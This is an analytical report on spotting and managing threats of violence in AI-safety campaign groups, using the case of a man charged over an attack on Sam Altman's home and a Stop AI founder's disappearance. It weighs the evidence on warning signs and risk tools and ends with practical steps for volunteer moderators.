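He faces federal and state charges. Federal prosecutors charged him on 13 April with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The U.S. attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. California brought eight charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and the penalties range from 19 years to life, according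 to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

Moreno-Gama's lawyer, Ward, says that he acted in a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone, and that prosecutors have charged vandalism as attempted murder. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that a judge refused to release him at a hearing in May. The judge accepted that he might be seriously ill, but cited the time he had spent planning and the danger to the public. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Ward replied that she had handed over what she intended to use and did not yet have to give the state the rest.

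By 8 July the defence was saying that he had been in acute psychosis on the day of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers were seeking diversion in June, but after the July hearing they told reporters that they were not pursuing it for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. Both the state and federal cases were still pending in July.

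Weeks of planning would not disprove psychosis, since most of the mentally ill attackers whom Fein and Vossekuil studied could still plan. In the January interview, he told Mills about a belief that many people share, with no sign of the personal mission that often marks a delusion. That does not settle the matter either, because his condition may have worsened over the next ten weeks.

### Both men against the eight warning behaviors

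In the table, "seen at the time" means that someone other than the man knew of the conduct before the lockdown or the attack. "Known only afterwards" covers conduct that investigators, lawyers or reporters made public later. "Absent" means only that no published account contains good evidence of the conduct. The entries include unproven allegations.

| Warning behavior | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
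| Pathway | Absent: the report that he had bought weapons is unconfirmed | Known only afterwards: weeks of alleged planning and the journey to California |
| Fixation | Seen at the time: he had given up most of his life to stopping one company, though so had his colleagues | Known only afterwards: the list of executives and investors |
| Identification | Absent | Seen at the time, weakly: his username and his talk of "Luigi-ing" |
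| Novel aggression | Seen at the time: the alleged assault on Hall | Absent: his parents say he had never harmed anyone |
| Energy burst | Absent: he dropped out of sight | Known only afterwards: the travel in his last days before the attack |
| Leakage | Seen at the time: callers told the police that he had talked of killing OpenAI staff | Seen at the time: his message to the podcast team |
| Last resort | Seen at the time: he renounced nonviolence | Known only afterwards: his document, which a vague post in December may have foreshadowed |
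| Direct threat | Absent: no evidence that he threatened OpenAI himself | Absent until he was at OpenAI's door |

Several of these entries are debatable. Novel aggression means violence unrelated to the target, and Kirchner allegedly hit Hall in a quarrel over money. If he wanted the money for a weapon, the assault belongs under pathway behavior, but if he simply lost his temper, it may be weak evidence of a threat to OpenAI. Moreno-Gama's username could belong to any fan of *Dune* who dislikes AI, and he told Mills that he disagreed with Mangione. If an assessor left out identification, only one sign that anybody saw before the attack would remain in his case.

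Kirchner showed four of the warning signs in time for someone to act on them and Moreno-Gama showed at most two, yet only Moreno-Gama is accused of an attack. This does not show that the signs were misleading, because Kirchner's colleagues and the police may have prevented an attack. Kirchner may also never have meant to hurt anybody at OpenAI.

### What each observer could reasonably have inferred

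Hall and the other Stop AI members had the clearest evidence in either case. They had known Kirchner for a long time and could see that a man who had organised nonviolent protests was now saying he had finished with nonviolence, days after allegedly punching someone. Their belief on Thursday that he was not an immediate threat looks mistaken only because he vanished on Friday. They had reasonable grounds for hope, since he had accepted responsibility and was still talking to them. The situation changed when he left his home empty with his phone inside. That could also have pointed to suicide, and Ellen wrote that he hoped Kirchner was alive.

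They also tried to leave him a way back. Their public statement ended by telling him that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". If last resort behavior comes from a belief that no other option is left, such a message is a sensible response, although nobody knows whether he read it. The expulsion may have had the opposite effect, because he lost the group he had founded in the week he was due in court. But the members could hardly have kept him after an assault, and staying in contact made the expulsion less harsh.

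Pause AI's moderators had much less to work with. A man they had apparently never met had written something ambiguous among 34 messages over two years. A warning was a proportionate response to the words, but it did not establish what he meant, and their account does not mention anyone asking him. They also could not see that he had brought up violence on another group's server.

His question on Stop AI's server was a stronger clue because it concerned violence itself, though it might also have come from a troll, someone looking for sympathisers, or someone who wanted to argue about the ethics of sabotage. The podcast reporters saw the same question as everyone else on the server, sent him one private message, and got a reply that ruled out most of the innocent explanations. He was not threatening anyone they could name, and he may have been showing off, but he had now mentioned a type of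 victim and an earlier killing.

By the end of January, the podcast team therefore knew more about his interest in violence than any other observer has reported knowing. Mills also heard him reject a killing because it would not achieve enough. That objection could disappear if he decided that an attack might inspire others, a hope Mills sees in the document police found on him. But he had also agreed to be interviewed about his views, denied supporting Mangione and predicted that few people would act. Mills writes that the remark about people excusing Mangione stands out now but did not then.

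The team could not have known in January that he would attack anyone. Prosecutors allege only weeks of preparation, so on the published account there was no weapon, date or travel plan to discover. The team did have enough to justify consulting someone trained in threat assessment, who would have given the private message more weight than the interview. He knew the interview was for broadcast, and his lawyer could later say he had publicly advocated peaceful measures.

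His parents and psychiatrist saw a young man who was becoming ill. Most people with psychosis never attack anyone, so the illness alone would not have suggested a threat to Altman. They would have seen it differently if they had known of his message about chief executives, and the reporters would have seen the message differently if they had known he would soon need a psychiatrist. Meloy and O'Toole noticed the same division in older cases, where relatives knew one part of the story and colleagues another. Here the reporters were also in a different state from his parents and psychiatrist, and knew him only online.

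### How many others sound like this

Nobody has counted how often people in AI campaign groups make violent statements, but the public record holds several examples from people who went on to hurt no one. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if the world treated developers of advanced AI in proportion to the danger, many would get a bullet in the head. Taken alone, that is more violent than anything Kirchner had said in public or Moreno-Gama is known to have posted on either server. Reichstadter's later protests included blocking doors and going on hunger strike, and the reports contain no accusation that he was violent toward people. Anyone who had ranked Stop AI's founders by the risk their 2024 posts suggested would have wrongly put Reichstadter first.

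The post about midnight is even less distinctive. In December 2024 the podcaster John Sherman released a documentary made with Stop AI called *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, and about 60,000 people watched it before he took it down. A clock close to midnight has been a symbol of catastrophe since the early years of the nuclear arms race, and many kinds of campaigns use the phrase "it's time to act". Pause AI itself exists to get frightened people to act. Only someone who already suspected him would be likely to read the word "actually" in his post as impatience with petitions and protests.

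Weiss-Blatt can fairly say that she saw trouble coming. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber", and cited Kirchner's remark that getting arrested is nothing if we are all going to die. But everyone who joined a blockade had accepted the risk of arrest for that reason. Stop AI then had about four full-time members and 15 or so volunteers. A rule based on the remark would have flagged much of the group, and would not have distinguished Kirchner from Kaufmyn, who waited for the police and accepted jail.

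"Luigi-ing" is harder to judge. Mangione has a large following online, and after the attack on Altman's home some anonymous users called for more attacks, one of them writing that it should happen every night. Most of these people will do nothing. But Moreno-Gama was describing his own interests in answer to a direct question, which is a better reason for concern than the slang, though it is still only one message. If the team had received similar replies from twenty people who talked like him, and only one had gone on to attack someone, nobody would have heard about the other nineteen.

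## How reliable the predictions are

Suppose an online community has 20,000 members, two of whom will attempt an attack this year. A moderator has a test that identifies 80% of future attackers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, the test would flag 1.6 of the two attackers and about 1,000 of the 19,998 other members. Roughly one in 626 flagged people would be a future attacker.

Statisticians call that share of flagged people who would in fact attack the positive predictive value. The 1,000 harmless people are false positives. The positive predictive value is so low because the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in the whole group, is only one in 10,000. A flagged member is 16 times as likely as the average member to be an attacker, but that chance is still only 16 in 10,000. The test would also miss one attacker in five.

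If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless members, it would flag about 20 of them, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 7%. For half of all flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than one harmless member in 12,500.

These inputs are all hypothetical. Nobody has measured how often members of AI campaign groups attempt attacks. In most groups, in most years, probably no member attempts one, in which case every flag would be wrong. No known test, when assessors used it before an attack, has performed as well as the hypothetical one.

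### Starting from one alarming person

Assessors usually start with one person who has already alarmed somebody, and that person's risk is higher than that of the community as a whole. Suppose, again using an imaginary figure, that 2% of people who speak of killing a named person go on to try. That is two attackers for every 98 non-attackers. In the survey by Almond and colleagues, planning, an energy burst and novel aggression each roughly tripled the odds of violence. Tripling the odds here gives six attackers for every 98 non-attackers, or a risk of about 6%. An assessor who learned that the person had begun planning would have good reason to act, although about 94 of every 100 people in the same position would never attack.

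The survey's estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for planning is 1.9 to 8.3 times the odds, which would put the risk between 4% and 14%. For someone who showed all three signs, multiplying the three estimates gives a risk of about 45%, but the low ends of the ranges give 8% and the high ends give 89%. That calculation is too imprecise to use for decisions about a person.

There are stronger reasons to doubt that the tripling applies to planned attacks. In the survey, 52% of people had gone on to be violent, and even a shove counted. An odds ratio can in principle hold at any starting risk, but only if the signs work the same way in the new group. Someone who shoves a neighbour after days of brooding might well report both planning and an energy burst. The same signs could be weaker or much stronger evidence about a man who might travel to another state to kill an executive.

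Studies differ even on whether some warning signs are more common in violent or non-violent cases. Challacombe and Lucas studied 58 cases from the American sovereign citizen movement, whose followers deny that the government has authority over them. Allely and Wicks report that novel aggression and energy bursts were more common in the non-violent cases in that study. Almond and colleagues used a statistical procedure to choose the strongest signs out of eight, which tends to exaggerate the strength of the chosen signs. Nobody appears to have repeated their analysis on new people.

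An assessor can also count the same evidence twice. If he put the starting risk at 2% partly because the person had been asking about the target's movements, he shouldn't then triple the odds because of those same questions.

The 2019 terrorism study by Meloy and colleagues, which covered 33 attackers and 23 non-attackers, allows a rough check. It almost certainly found that 80% of the people who showed pathway behavior were attackers and 20% were not. Allely and Wicks instead write that 80% of the attackers and 20% of the non-attackers showed it. But for every warning behavior where they give both percentages, the two add up to exactly 100, as shares of the same people would.

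On that reading, attackers made up 80% of the people who had planned, compared with 59% of the whole sample. The odds of being an attacker were therefore about 2.8 times as high among people who had planned as in the whole sample, and the same increase would take a 2% risk to just over 5%. That is close to the survey's result, though hindsight probably inflates both. On the same reading, the 18% that Allely and Wicks give for direct threats would mean that attackers were 18% of the people who made one, and that only about two of the 33 attackers had done so. This fits a remark by Almond and colleagues that about a fifth of the whole sample had made direct threats.

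### How well the structured tools perform

Professionals usually use structured tools such as the TRAP-18 rather than multiplying odds. Allely and Wicks found 17 studies of the TRAP-18. In all of them, researchers applied it to people whose outcomes were already known, and the tool's developer co-authored ten of the studies.

The newest broad review reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 people in total. Thirteen of the studies concerned the TRAP-18. None of the 20 was prospective, meaning that researchers assessed people first and then waited to see what they did. The reviewers' search stopped at the end of 2021, but they also read seven newer papers, including one that applied the TRAP-18 to 101 people who took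 part in the attack on the US Capitol. They still knew of no prospective study of any tool for violent extremism.

Agreement between assessors is easier to test. When researchers scored the same cases independently, their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. Working practitioners agreed less in one of the two studies that tested them. That study used the ERG22+, which the prison and probation service of England and Wales developed for extremist offenders. Two researchers who had used the tool for more than five years reached 0.93 on 50 cases, while 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 and 0.59 on two cases. On the first of those two cases, the more experienced practitioners reached 0.55 and the others 0.29.

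In the other study, eight practitioners of varying experience reached an agreement score of 0.80 with a short German checklist for Islamist extremism. A shorter and narrower list may be easier to apply consistently, though the practitioners scored only six case summaries. Consistency matters because if two trained people disagree about the same file, at least one of them is wrong.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues could combine only four studies, covering 238 people, that compared total TRAP-18 scores between people who had committed extremist violence and people who had not. The average correlation between score and violence was 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. Established tools for predicting ordinary reoffending, which researchers have tested for decades on far larger samples, have correlations between about 0.30 and 0.48. A newer tool for predicting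 a much rarer act is unlikely to be that much better, and the reviewers suspect that biased samples explain part of the gap.

The individual studies justify that suspicion. Their correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. The highest came from a study of 44 homeless men in Madrid with severe mental illness and a prison record. The tool perfectly separated the violent extremists from the rest, but only two of the men had committed extremist violence. The lowest correlation came from the 33 attackers and 23 non-attackers described above, who are more like the people a threat assessor would meet.

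Commercial interest is another reason for caution. The TRAP-18 is a commercial product, and Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues note that its developer may receive royalties. They do not suggest misconduct, but they cite research showing that tools tend to perform better when their own developers test them.

Hardly any of this research measures how many harmless people the tools would flag. The main exception is a German study by Böckler and colleagues of 80 people convicted of Islamist offences. Twenty had attempted or carried out an attack, and the other 60 had raised money, spread propaganda or gone abroad to join a terrorist group. Based on the rates that Allely and Wicks report, the TRAP-18 correctly identified 16 of the 20 attackers and wrongly flagged four of the other 60. Its positive predictive value was therefore 80%, and its results were close to those of the imaginary test at the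 start of this section.

That figure depends on a sample in which a quarter of the people were attackers. The table applies the same error rates to two hypothetical groups in which attackers are rarer.

| Group | Share who attack | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 German offenders | 25% | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| A caseload of 1,000 people who have caused alarm | 2% | 16 | about 65 | 20% |
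| A community of 20,000 | 0.01% | 1.6 | about 1,330 | 0.1% |

Even the 20% is probably too high. The TRAP-18 has no official cut-off score, so researchers must choose one to sort people into attackers and others, and a cut-off chosen after seeing the results will look more accurate than it would be on new cases. Nine of the 60 non-attackers had also taken part in fighting abroad or used weapons of war there, so the two groups were not fully distinct. One strength of the study is that the raters did not know which group each person belonged to.

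The tool can also miss attackers. Brugh and colleagues applied it to 77 lone actors inspired by jihadism who had planned or carried out attacks. Under its rules, three of them needed neither monitoring nor active management. The researchers had only public sources and marked an average of nine of the 18 items as unknown. Desperation, fixation and leakage were among the items they most often could not judge. Someone who knows a person only through a chat server would probably have to mark even more items as unknown.

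Researchers agree more about a few individual signs than about the tool as a whole. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (2026), which the tool's developer co-wrote, reports that four behaviors have separated attackers from non-attackers in several studies: pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. It cites three studies, but according to Allely and Wicks, only pathway (planning) and last resort (desperation) did so in all three. Identification did not significantly separate the two groups among the German offenders, and energy bursts were more common among non-attackers in the study of sovereign citizens. Pathway and last resort therefore deserve the most weight.

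No published study has tested the tools as professionals are meant to use them. An assessor using the TRAP-18 is supposed to reach an overall judgement, but researchers have instead counted how many items were present. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether assessors' final judgements of low, moderate or high risk predict extremist violence, or whether they add anything to a simple count.

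Other tools have even less evidence. *Risk and Threat Assessment Instruments for Violent Extremism* (Clesle, Knäble and Rettenberger, 2024) compared nine and found that data on how well they predict were seldom available. One of the nine is RADAR-iTE, a German set of rules for judging the acute risk from Islamists, and Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found no published validation study of it. Agencies may hold unpublished results, but outsiders can't check them. When someone confidently says that a person "scored high" on such a tool, it is worth asking what happened to other people with the same score.

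### Software that looks for warning signs

A program could read every message in a large community, which no volunteer can do. Research on predicting violence by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, has grown quickly since 2018. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 such models from 38 studies, with data on more than two million people in total.

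Most of the researchers reported the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen violent person a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violent one. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which is the proportion of people who are violent. If that proportion is very small, a model could rank people very well and still produce a thousand false alarms for every true one.

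The figures may also overstate how well the models work. A model can learn patterns peculiar to its own data, such as one hospital's record-keeping habits, and then fail elsewhere. Kozhevnikova and colleagues found that only three of the 38 research teams had tested their model on people from another place or time. They judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable, though models of this kind need more than 20. Only eight teams had checked whether the predicted risks matched the actual rates of violence, for example whether about one in ten of the people given a 10% risk turned out to be violent. A moderator would need this kind of accuracy most, to tell a 6% risk from a 0.1% risk.

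Very little of this work concerns anything like an online campaign group. Most of the models predict crime, reoffending or assaults on hospital wards. Two studies dealt with extremism, and 61% of the people in them were positive cases. Five studies used software to analyse text, but the text came from police reports and medical records, where a professional had already picked out what mattered. Forum posts, by contrast, are full of jokes, quotations and arguments about hypothetical cases.

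There is some evidence that the warning behaviors leave traces in writing. Kupper and Meloy read the manifestos of 30 attackers and plotters and found 17 of the 18 TRAP-18 items in them, according to Allely and Wicks. Every manifesto contained leakage, 90% showed fixation and 87% showed last resort thinking. However, the readers were human, and they had no comparison group of angry manifestos by people who never hurt anyone. Attackers also tend to publish such documents shortly before they act, or leave them for the police to find.

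Today's language models process text far better than the older software in the review and can probably recognise sarcasm and slang more often, but the shortage of examples remains. To learn what distinguishes a future attacker's messages, developers would need many messages from people who later attacked and many from similar people who did not, and there are too few attackers to provide enough. Some of the most informative communications would also be missing, since the terrorists in Rose and Morrison's study mostly shared their plans in speech or by private message.

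Scanning messages also multiplies mistakes. Suppose each of the 20,000 members posts 100 messages a year and the software wrongly flags only one harmless message in 1,000. It would raise about 2,000 false alarms a year. If the errors fell at random, nearly one harmless member in ten would be flagged at least once during the year, more than the 5% in the first calculation. But the errors would probably fall mostly on the members who write most often about death, violence and deadlines, many of whom are arguing against violence.

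Software can still be useful for narrower jobs. It could alert a moderator within minutes to a message that names a person and a date or, once someone is worried about a member, collect everything that member has written. In both cases a person reads the messages and decides what they mean. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recommend models whose reasoning people can follow, which for a moderator means seeing the passage that triggered the alert and the conversation around it.

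### Managing people without forecasting

Practitioners answer these calculations with the Secret Service's argument that their job is not to forecast attacks. Allely and Wicks take the same view of the TRAP-18 and say a threat assessor should plan how to help or contain the person whatever the assessment concludes. Similarly, a doctor treats high blood pressure without knowing which patients would otherwise have a stroke.

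The reply is strong because it changes how much harm a wrong prediction does. A step is worth taking if the good it does in the true cases outweighs the harm it does in the false ones. At a risk of 6%, a step affects about 16 harmless people for each dangerous one, so the good it does with the dangerous person must be at least 16 times the harm it does to a harmless one. A private conversation with a friend easily meets this test and may also help the harmless people. A police visit is harder to justify because it can do a harmless person much more harm. At a risk of one in 626, the good would have to be more than 600 times the harm, and most of the people affected would have done nothing to invite the step.

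For the same reason, a low positive predictive value is a good argument against searching a whole membership for suspicious people, but a poor one against responding to a particular person who has said something alarming. Nobody needed to screen thousands of people to find the man who told podcast reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs."

Police and security staff still have to make some predictions because, as Clesle and colleagues point out, they must decide where to use scarce resources. A team with 80 open cases and time for ten is predicting that the other 70 can wait, and researchers can measure how often such predictions are wrong.

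Practitioners who describe their work as management, and don't want people to judge them by their forecasts, need to show that what they do after a forecast makes violence less likely.

### What happened to the people who were managed

The best evidence comes from schools in Virginia, where the psychologist Dewey Cornell developed a procedure for responding to pupils' threats. A school team talks to the pupil and to witnesses, and separates threats that the pupil can explain or take back from threats that call for protective measures. In a trial published in 2012, Cornell and two colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools to use the procedure or carry on as before, and followed 201 pupils who had made threats. Schools that used it were more likely to offer the pupil counselling and meet the parents, and less likely to give the pupil a long suspension or a transfer to another school.

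This study has the strongest design in the field, and it supports part of the practitioners' case. Most pupils who make threats are false positives, and the procedure led schools to treat them less harshly. The sample of 201 pupils was too small to show whether the procedure prevents shootings.

In a larger study, published in 2018, Cornell and colleagues analysed 1,865 threat cases from 785 Virginia schools. The odds that a pupil would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times as high if the team had classed it as serious, with a plausible range from five to 30. The teams' judgement was therefore informative, and probably better than this figure suggests, because the schools took more precautions in the cases they thought serious. However, the schools reported on their own cases, and teams may have remembered a threat as more serious if they knew the pupil had tried to carry it out.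 Most of the threats also concerned ordinary school violence, such as hitting another pupil, so the result has the same weakness as the survey of adult threateners.

Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre deals with a problem closer to the one facing AI companies. Its police officers and mental health staff have worked together since 2006 on cases of people who pester or threaten politicians and the royal family. In an account of the centre's first 100 cases, its staff reported that more than four in five of the people had a psychotic illness. After the centre intervened, local services admitted more than half of the 100 to hospital, and community teams took on many of the others. A later study by two of the centre's psychiatrists found that people caused less concern and had less contact with the police after the centre intervened than before.

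The centre clearly finds ill people whom the health service had lost track of and gets them treatment, which is worth doing even if none of them would have attacked anyone. The evidence that it reduces danger is weaker. The before-and-after study had no comparison group, and people come to the centre's attention when their behavior is at its worst, so some would have calmed down anyway. Patients in hospital also have fewer chances to write letters or approach a palace. Attacks on British public figures are so rare that the researchers had to measure nuisance and alarm instead.

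The approach may not suit everyone who threatens an AI company, because it works mainly by treating mental illness. Someone who is not ill but has reasoned his way to violence would need a different response. Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was psychotic on the day of the attack. If they are right, he is the kind of person such a unit is meant to find.

### Why a prevented attack is hard to count

Successful intervention makes predictions look less accurate than they were. Suppose a team flags 100 people, ten of whom would attack if nobody intervened, and its help stops eight of the ten. Two attacks follow. Anyone checking the records later would count two correct warnings and 98 apparent false alarms, a positive predictive value of 2%, although the true figure was 10%. A team that wrongly flagged 100 harmless people would see no attacks and could claim all 100 cases as successes.

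The terrorism study by Meloy and colleagues has this problem. Thirteen of its 23 non-attackers came from an American agency that had managed them for at least two years, and nobody knows how many would have attacked without that management.

A randomised trial would solve this in theory, because the group without help would show what happens when nobody intervenes. But attacks are so rare that such a trial is almost impossible. If one person in 10,000 attempted an attack each year and management halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 470,000 people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer if they enrolled only people who had already caused serious alarm, but no responsible team would agree to leave half of those people without help.

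Researchers have partial substitutes. They can compare two kinds of help in a randomized trial, as the Virginia trial did in effect, since every school responded to threats in some way. They can also measure intermediate outcomes, such as whether someone stopped contacting the target, gave up a weapon or went back to work. Almond and colleagues suggest recording warning behaviors from the moment somebody makes a threat and then following the person over time, or coming as close to that as old records allow. For example, an assessor could score a police file using only the pages written before the outcome, without knowing the outcome.

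Disrupted plots are the easiest successes to count. When the police find a weapon, a list of names and a date, it is reasonable to believe they stopped an attack. Some planners give up on their own, though, so even then the number of attacks prevented is an estimate.

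## What moderators and organisers can do

A moderator can respond to an alarming message with a private talk without first judging how dangerous the sender is, because the talk does little harm to a member who poses no threat. The steps below adapt the Secret Service's guides for police and schools, and advice for people who run online groups. Nobody appears to have tested them in a political movement run by volunteers.

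### Choosing a responsible person and a deputy

One person should receive every concern about violence, with a deputy to cover when that person is asleep, away or a close friend of the member in question. *Enhancing School Safety Using a Threat Assessment Model* (Alathari, Drysdale and colleagues, 2018) advises schools to choose a leader in advance and to decide who will interview the pupil, who will talk to others and who will keep the record. An excerpt from the book *Stop the Killing* on Police1 recommends giving each case to one named person so that nothing gets lost when people leave. Volunteers leave often, so a shared email address is safer than somebody's personal inbox.

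The responsible person will hear mostly about members in distress. Alathari and colleagues report that in 2016–17 the most common tips to Safe2Tell, Colorado's reporting line for schools, were about suicide, bullying, drugs, self-harm and depression. Threats of violence came sixth and planned school attacks seventh. Some schools therefore call the team that handles such reports an "Assessment and Care Team". A campaign group could choose a similar name, because a member who would never report a friend as a threat might well mention that the friend has stopped sleeping.

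### Saving and sorting the message

Whoever sees the message should save it before doing anything else. *A Guide to Online Community Moderation*, from New Zealand's online safety organisation Netsafe, gives this order for harmful posts: take a screenshot, remove the post, message the user if that seems useful, and log what happened. The copy should include the surrounding conversation, the date and time, and the account's ID number, since display names change. When a moderator bans someone, Discord offers to delete that person's recent messages, and the moderator should decline until someone has copied them. A post that contains a home address has to come down quickly, but a worrying question can often stay up with a short comment that a moderator will reply.

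The responsible person then decides how urgent the case is. There is immediate danger if somebody could get hurt before anyone has time to talk to the member, for example if he writes that he is on his way to a company's office or posts a farewell. Whoever sees such a message calls the emergency services first, then the responsible person. The U.S. Secret Service likewise tells police units to deal with an imminent threat before assessing anyone.

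A message is cause for concern if it suggests that a member is moving towards violence but there is still time to talk to them. Examples are a question about an executive's travel, praise for an attacker, or a sudden change that worries people who know the member. The threshold should be low, because the next step is only a conversation.

Fear, anger at companies, forecasts of extinction and general arguments about ethics are ordinary speech and need no action against the member. The Secret Service keeps even reports that it considers unfounded, because a later report may change their meaning. If a campaign group did the same, its file of members' opinions could leak. A sensible compromise is to keep one line on what was reported and why the case was closed, and to delete it after a year if no further reports come in.

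Worrying speech is hard to tell from ordinary speech in these groups. The November 2025 version of Pause AI's *Communication Strategy* encourages members to show anger and to feel personally responsible, with the words "You need to be the one to do this." A moderator therefore cannot treat talk of personal duty as a warning sign unless the duty is to do something violent. The same page urges members to admit uncertainty and to inspire hope, which works against the despair that often comes before violence. Organisers could also specify what members are responsible for doing, such as writing to a politician or joining a lawful protest.

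### Asking direct questions

Someone the member trusts should talk to him, with the responsible person's knowledge and support. If he has no friends in the group, a private message from a moderator who has been civil to him will do. The Secret Service advises its interviewers to be calm and truthful, to explain why they are there, to offer choices and to ask what would help. It suggests opening with "We are concerned that you might hurt someone," and then offering to work out something better together. A volunteer should have the conversation by phone or video call, and should not have it at all if he is afraid of the member. He should explain at the start that he cannot keep a secret if somebody might get hurt.

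The friend begins with open questions, but a vague conversation can leave both people relieved without settling anything, so at some point the friend has to ask directly.

| Question | If the answer is worrying | If it is reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| What has gone wrong for you lately? | A lost job, a break-up or a court date gives others something to help with and shows when he may be at his worst. | The cause may lie elsewhere, so ask what changed. |
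| Are you thinking about hurting anyone in particular? | A named person may need protection, and the responsible person takes over that day. | Ask whether he means a company or a type of person. |
| Have you thought about how you would do it? | He has moved from anger to planning, and volunteers should not handle that alone. | The case is less urgent, but his conduct has to fit the answer. |
| Do you have what you would need? | Any plan becomes more urgent. A relative may be able to take a weapon away for a while. | Ask again later, because this can change in a day. |
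| Is there a date when you would have to act? | The group knows how little time it has. | A forecast of when AI will become dangerous is not a date for violence. |
| Are you thinking about killing yourself? | He needs help today, whatever he says about other people. | Thank him and tell him he can come back to it. |

Research on suicide has found no sign that asking about it makes people more suicidal, so a friend need not avoid asking. Many harmless people own weapons, so owning one means little without the other answers. As in the survey of people who had made threats, the most worrying combination is a plan and the belief that no other option is left.

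A denial is not enough to rule out a risk of violence. Alathari and colleagues describe a 15-year-old who posted about suicide in the months before he killed four friends at his school in 2014. Two people asked him about the posts, and he told them he was joking or having a bad moment. Police units check such answers against other sources, and the Secret Service treats unexplained differences in a person's behaviour across settings as a possible sign of concealment. Volunteers can read a member's posts on their own server and speak to one person who knows him well, but they should leave searching court records or visiting his home to professionals.

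### Warning, restricting, banning or staying in contact

Most research on bans concerns whole communities on large platforms. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that after Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, many of their users left and those who stayed used far less hate speech. When the forums The_Donald and Incels moved from Reddit to websites of their own, fewer people took part, but some of the content became more extreme.

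Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied Voat, a smaller site that took in many users of banned Reddit forums. Toxicity on Voat doubled, although in most months fewer than 5% of newcomers reached a central position. Members of loosely organised forums scattered across the site, while close-knit ideological groups formed their own enclaves.

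Some people leave a movement after a ban. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum that helps people leave the "manosphere", a set of online movements about men's grievances. Participation in the forum rose after Reddit banned a related radical community, without a spike in toxic posts.

These studies are only loosely relevant to a group thinking of banning one member. They measured what people wrote, not whether anyone was violent, and a member banned alone has no companions to move with. They still suggest that a ban improves the conversation among those who remain, and that those who leave may calm down, quit or get worse.

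Threat managers' advice on school expulsion is more relevant to bans. The U.S. Secret Service (2021) found that a bystander's report had stopped every one of the disrupted school plots it studied, and one lesson it draws from them is that removing a pupil does not remove the risk. Campus Safety's *A Guide for Conducting Threat Assessments in Schools* accordingly advises teams to consider how suspension or expulsion would affect their ability to monitor the pupil. Likewise, a ban protects the group but can cut a person off from the last people who would notice a change.

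In *Overview of CSTAG*, Cornell (2025), the psychologist behind the Virginia trials, writes that many schools without a formal procedure remove pupils automatically, even in minor cases. Cornell has a financial interest in training schools to use his alternative, though the randomised trial supports him on this point.

Keeping a worrying member in the group makes sense only if the people he talks to there reject violence, and members who are afraid of him should not have to share a space with him. The FBI describes healthy relationships and interests as "anchors" that can hold a person back from violence, but a friend who approves of violence has the opposite effect. Before a pupil killed a fellow pupil and the principal in a 1997 school attack, he told friends that he meant to frighten the boys who bullied him. According to Alathari and colleagues, some of the friends answered that he would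 have to shoot people or the bullying would continue.

Each response suits a different situation:

- A warning is enough when a member has broken a rule and everyone knows what he meant. It is a poor answer to an ambiguous remark, because it tells him how the group feels and tells the group nothing about him.
- A restriction, such as a fortnight away from public channels, buys time for a conversation and is easy to reverse.
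- A ban is right if he has assaulted or threatened members, tried to recruit others for violence, or kept asking where somebody lives. It is also right if he ignores a restriction.
- Contact can go with any of these. Stop AI combined it with expulsion after Kirchner's alleged assault.

Organisers who need to ban a member can learn from how employers handle dismissals. ISC's *Managing Risk of Adverse Involuntary Employee Separations* (2024), a guide from the committee that sets security standards for US federal buildings, recommends assessing the risk before a dismissal, planning how to give the news, managing access to premises and computer systems, and staying alert afterwards. For a campaign group, access means shared documents, passwords, member lists and the addresses of private meetings. One person should tell the member privately, give a short reason, say whether he can appeal, and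 name somebody he can still write to.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence, with immediate loss of access, a right of appeal, and referral to the police when appropriate. A company loses little by closing an account, because it had no friendship with the user that could have helped him. A campaign group that copies this policy gives up its friendship with the person, which is the main thing it has to offer.

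### Recording the reasons and following up

The record should state what the member said, what the group decided and why, and what would change the decision. A written reason will be much more useful than memory if someone asks a year later why nobody called the police. The group should also set a date for its next contact with the member, and make it earlier if it knows of a court hearing or a deadline he has mentioned.

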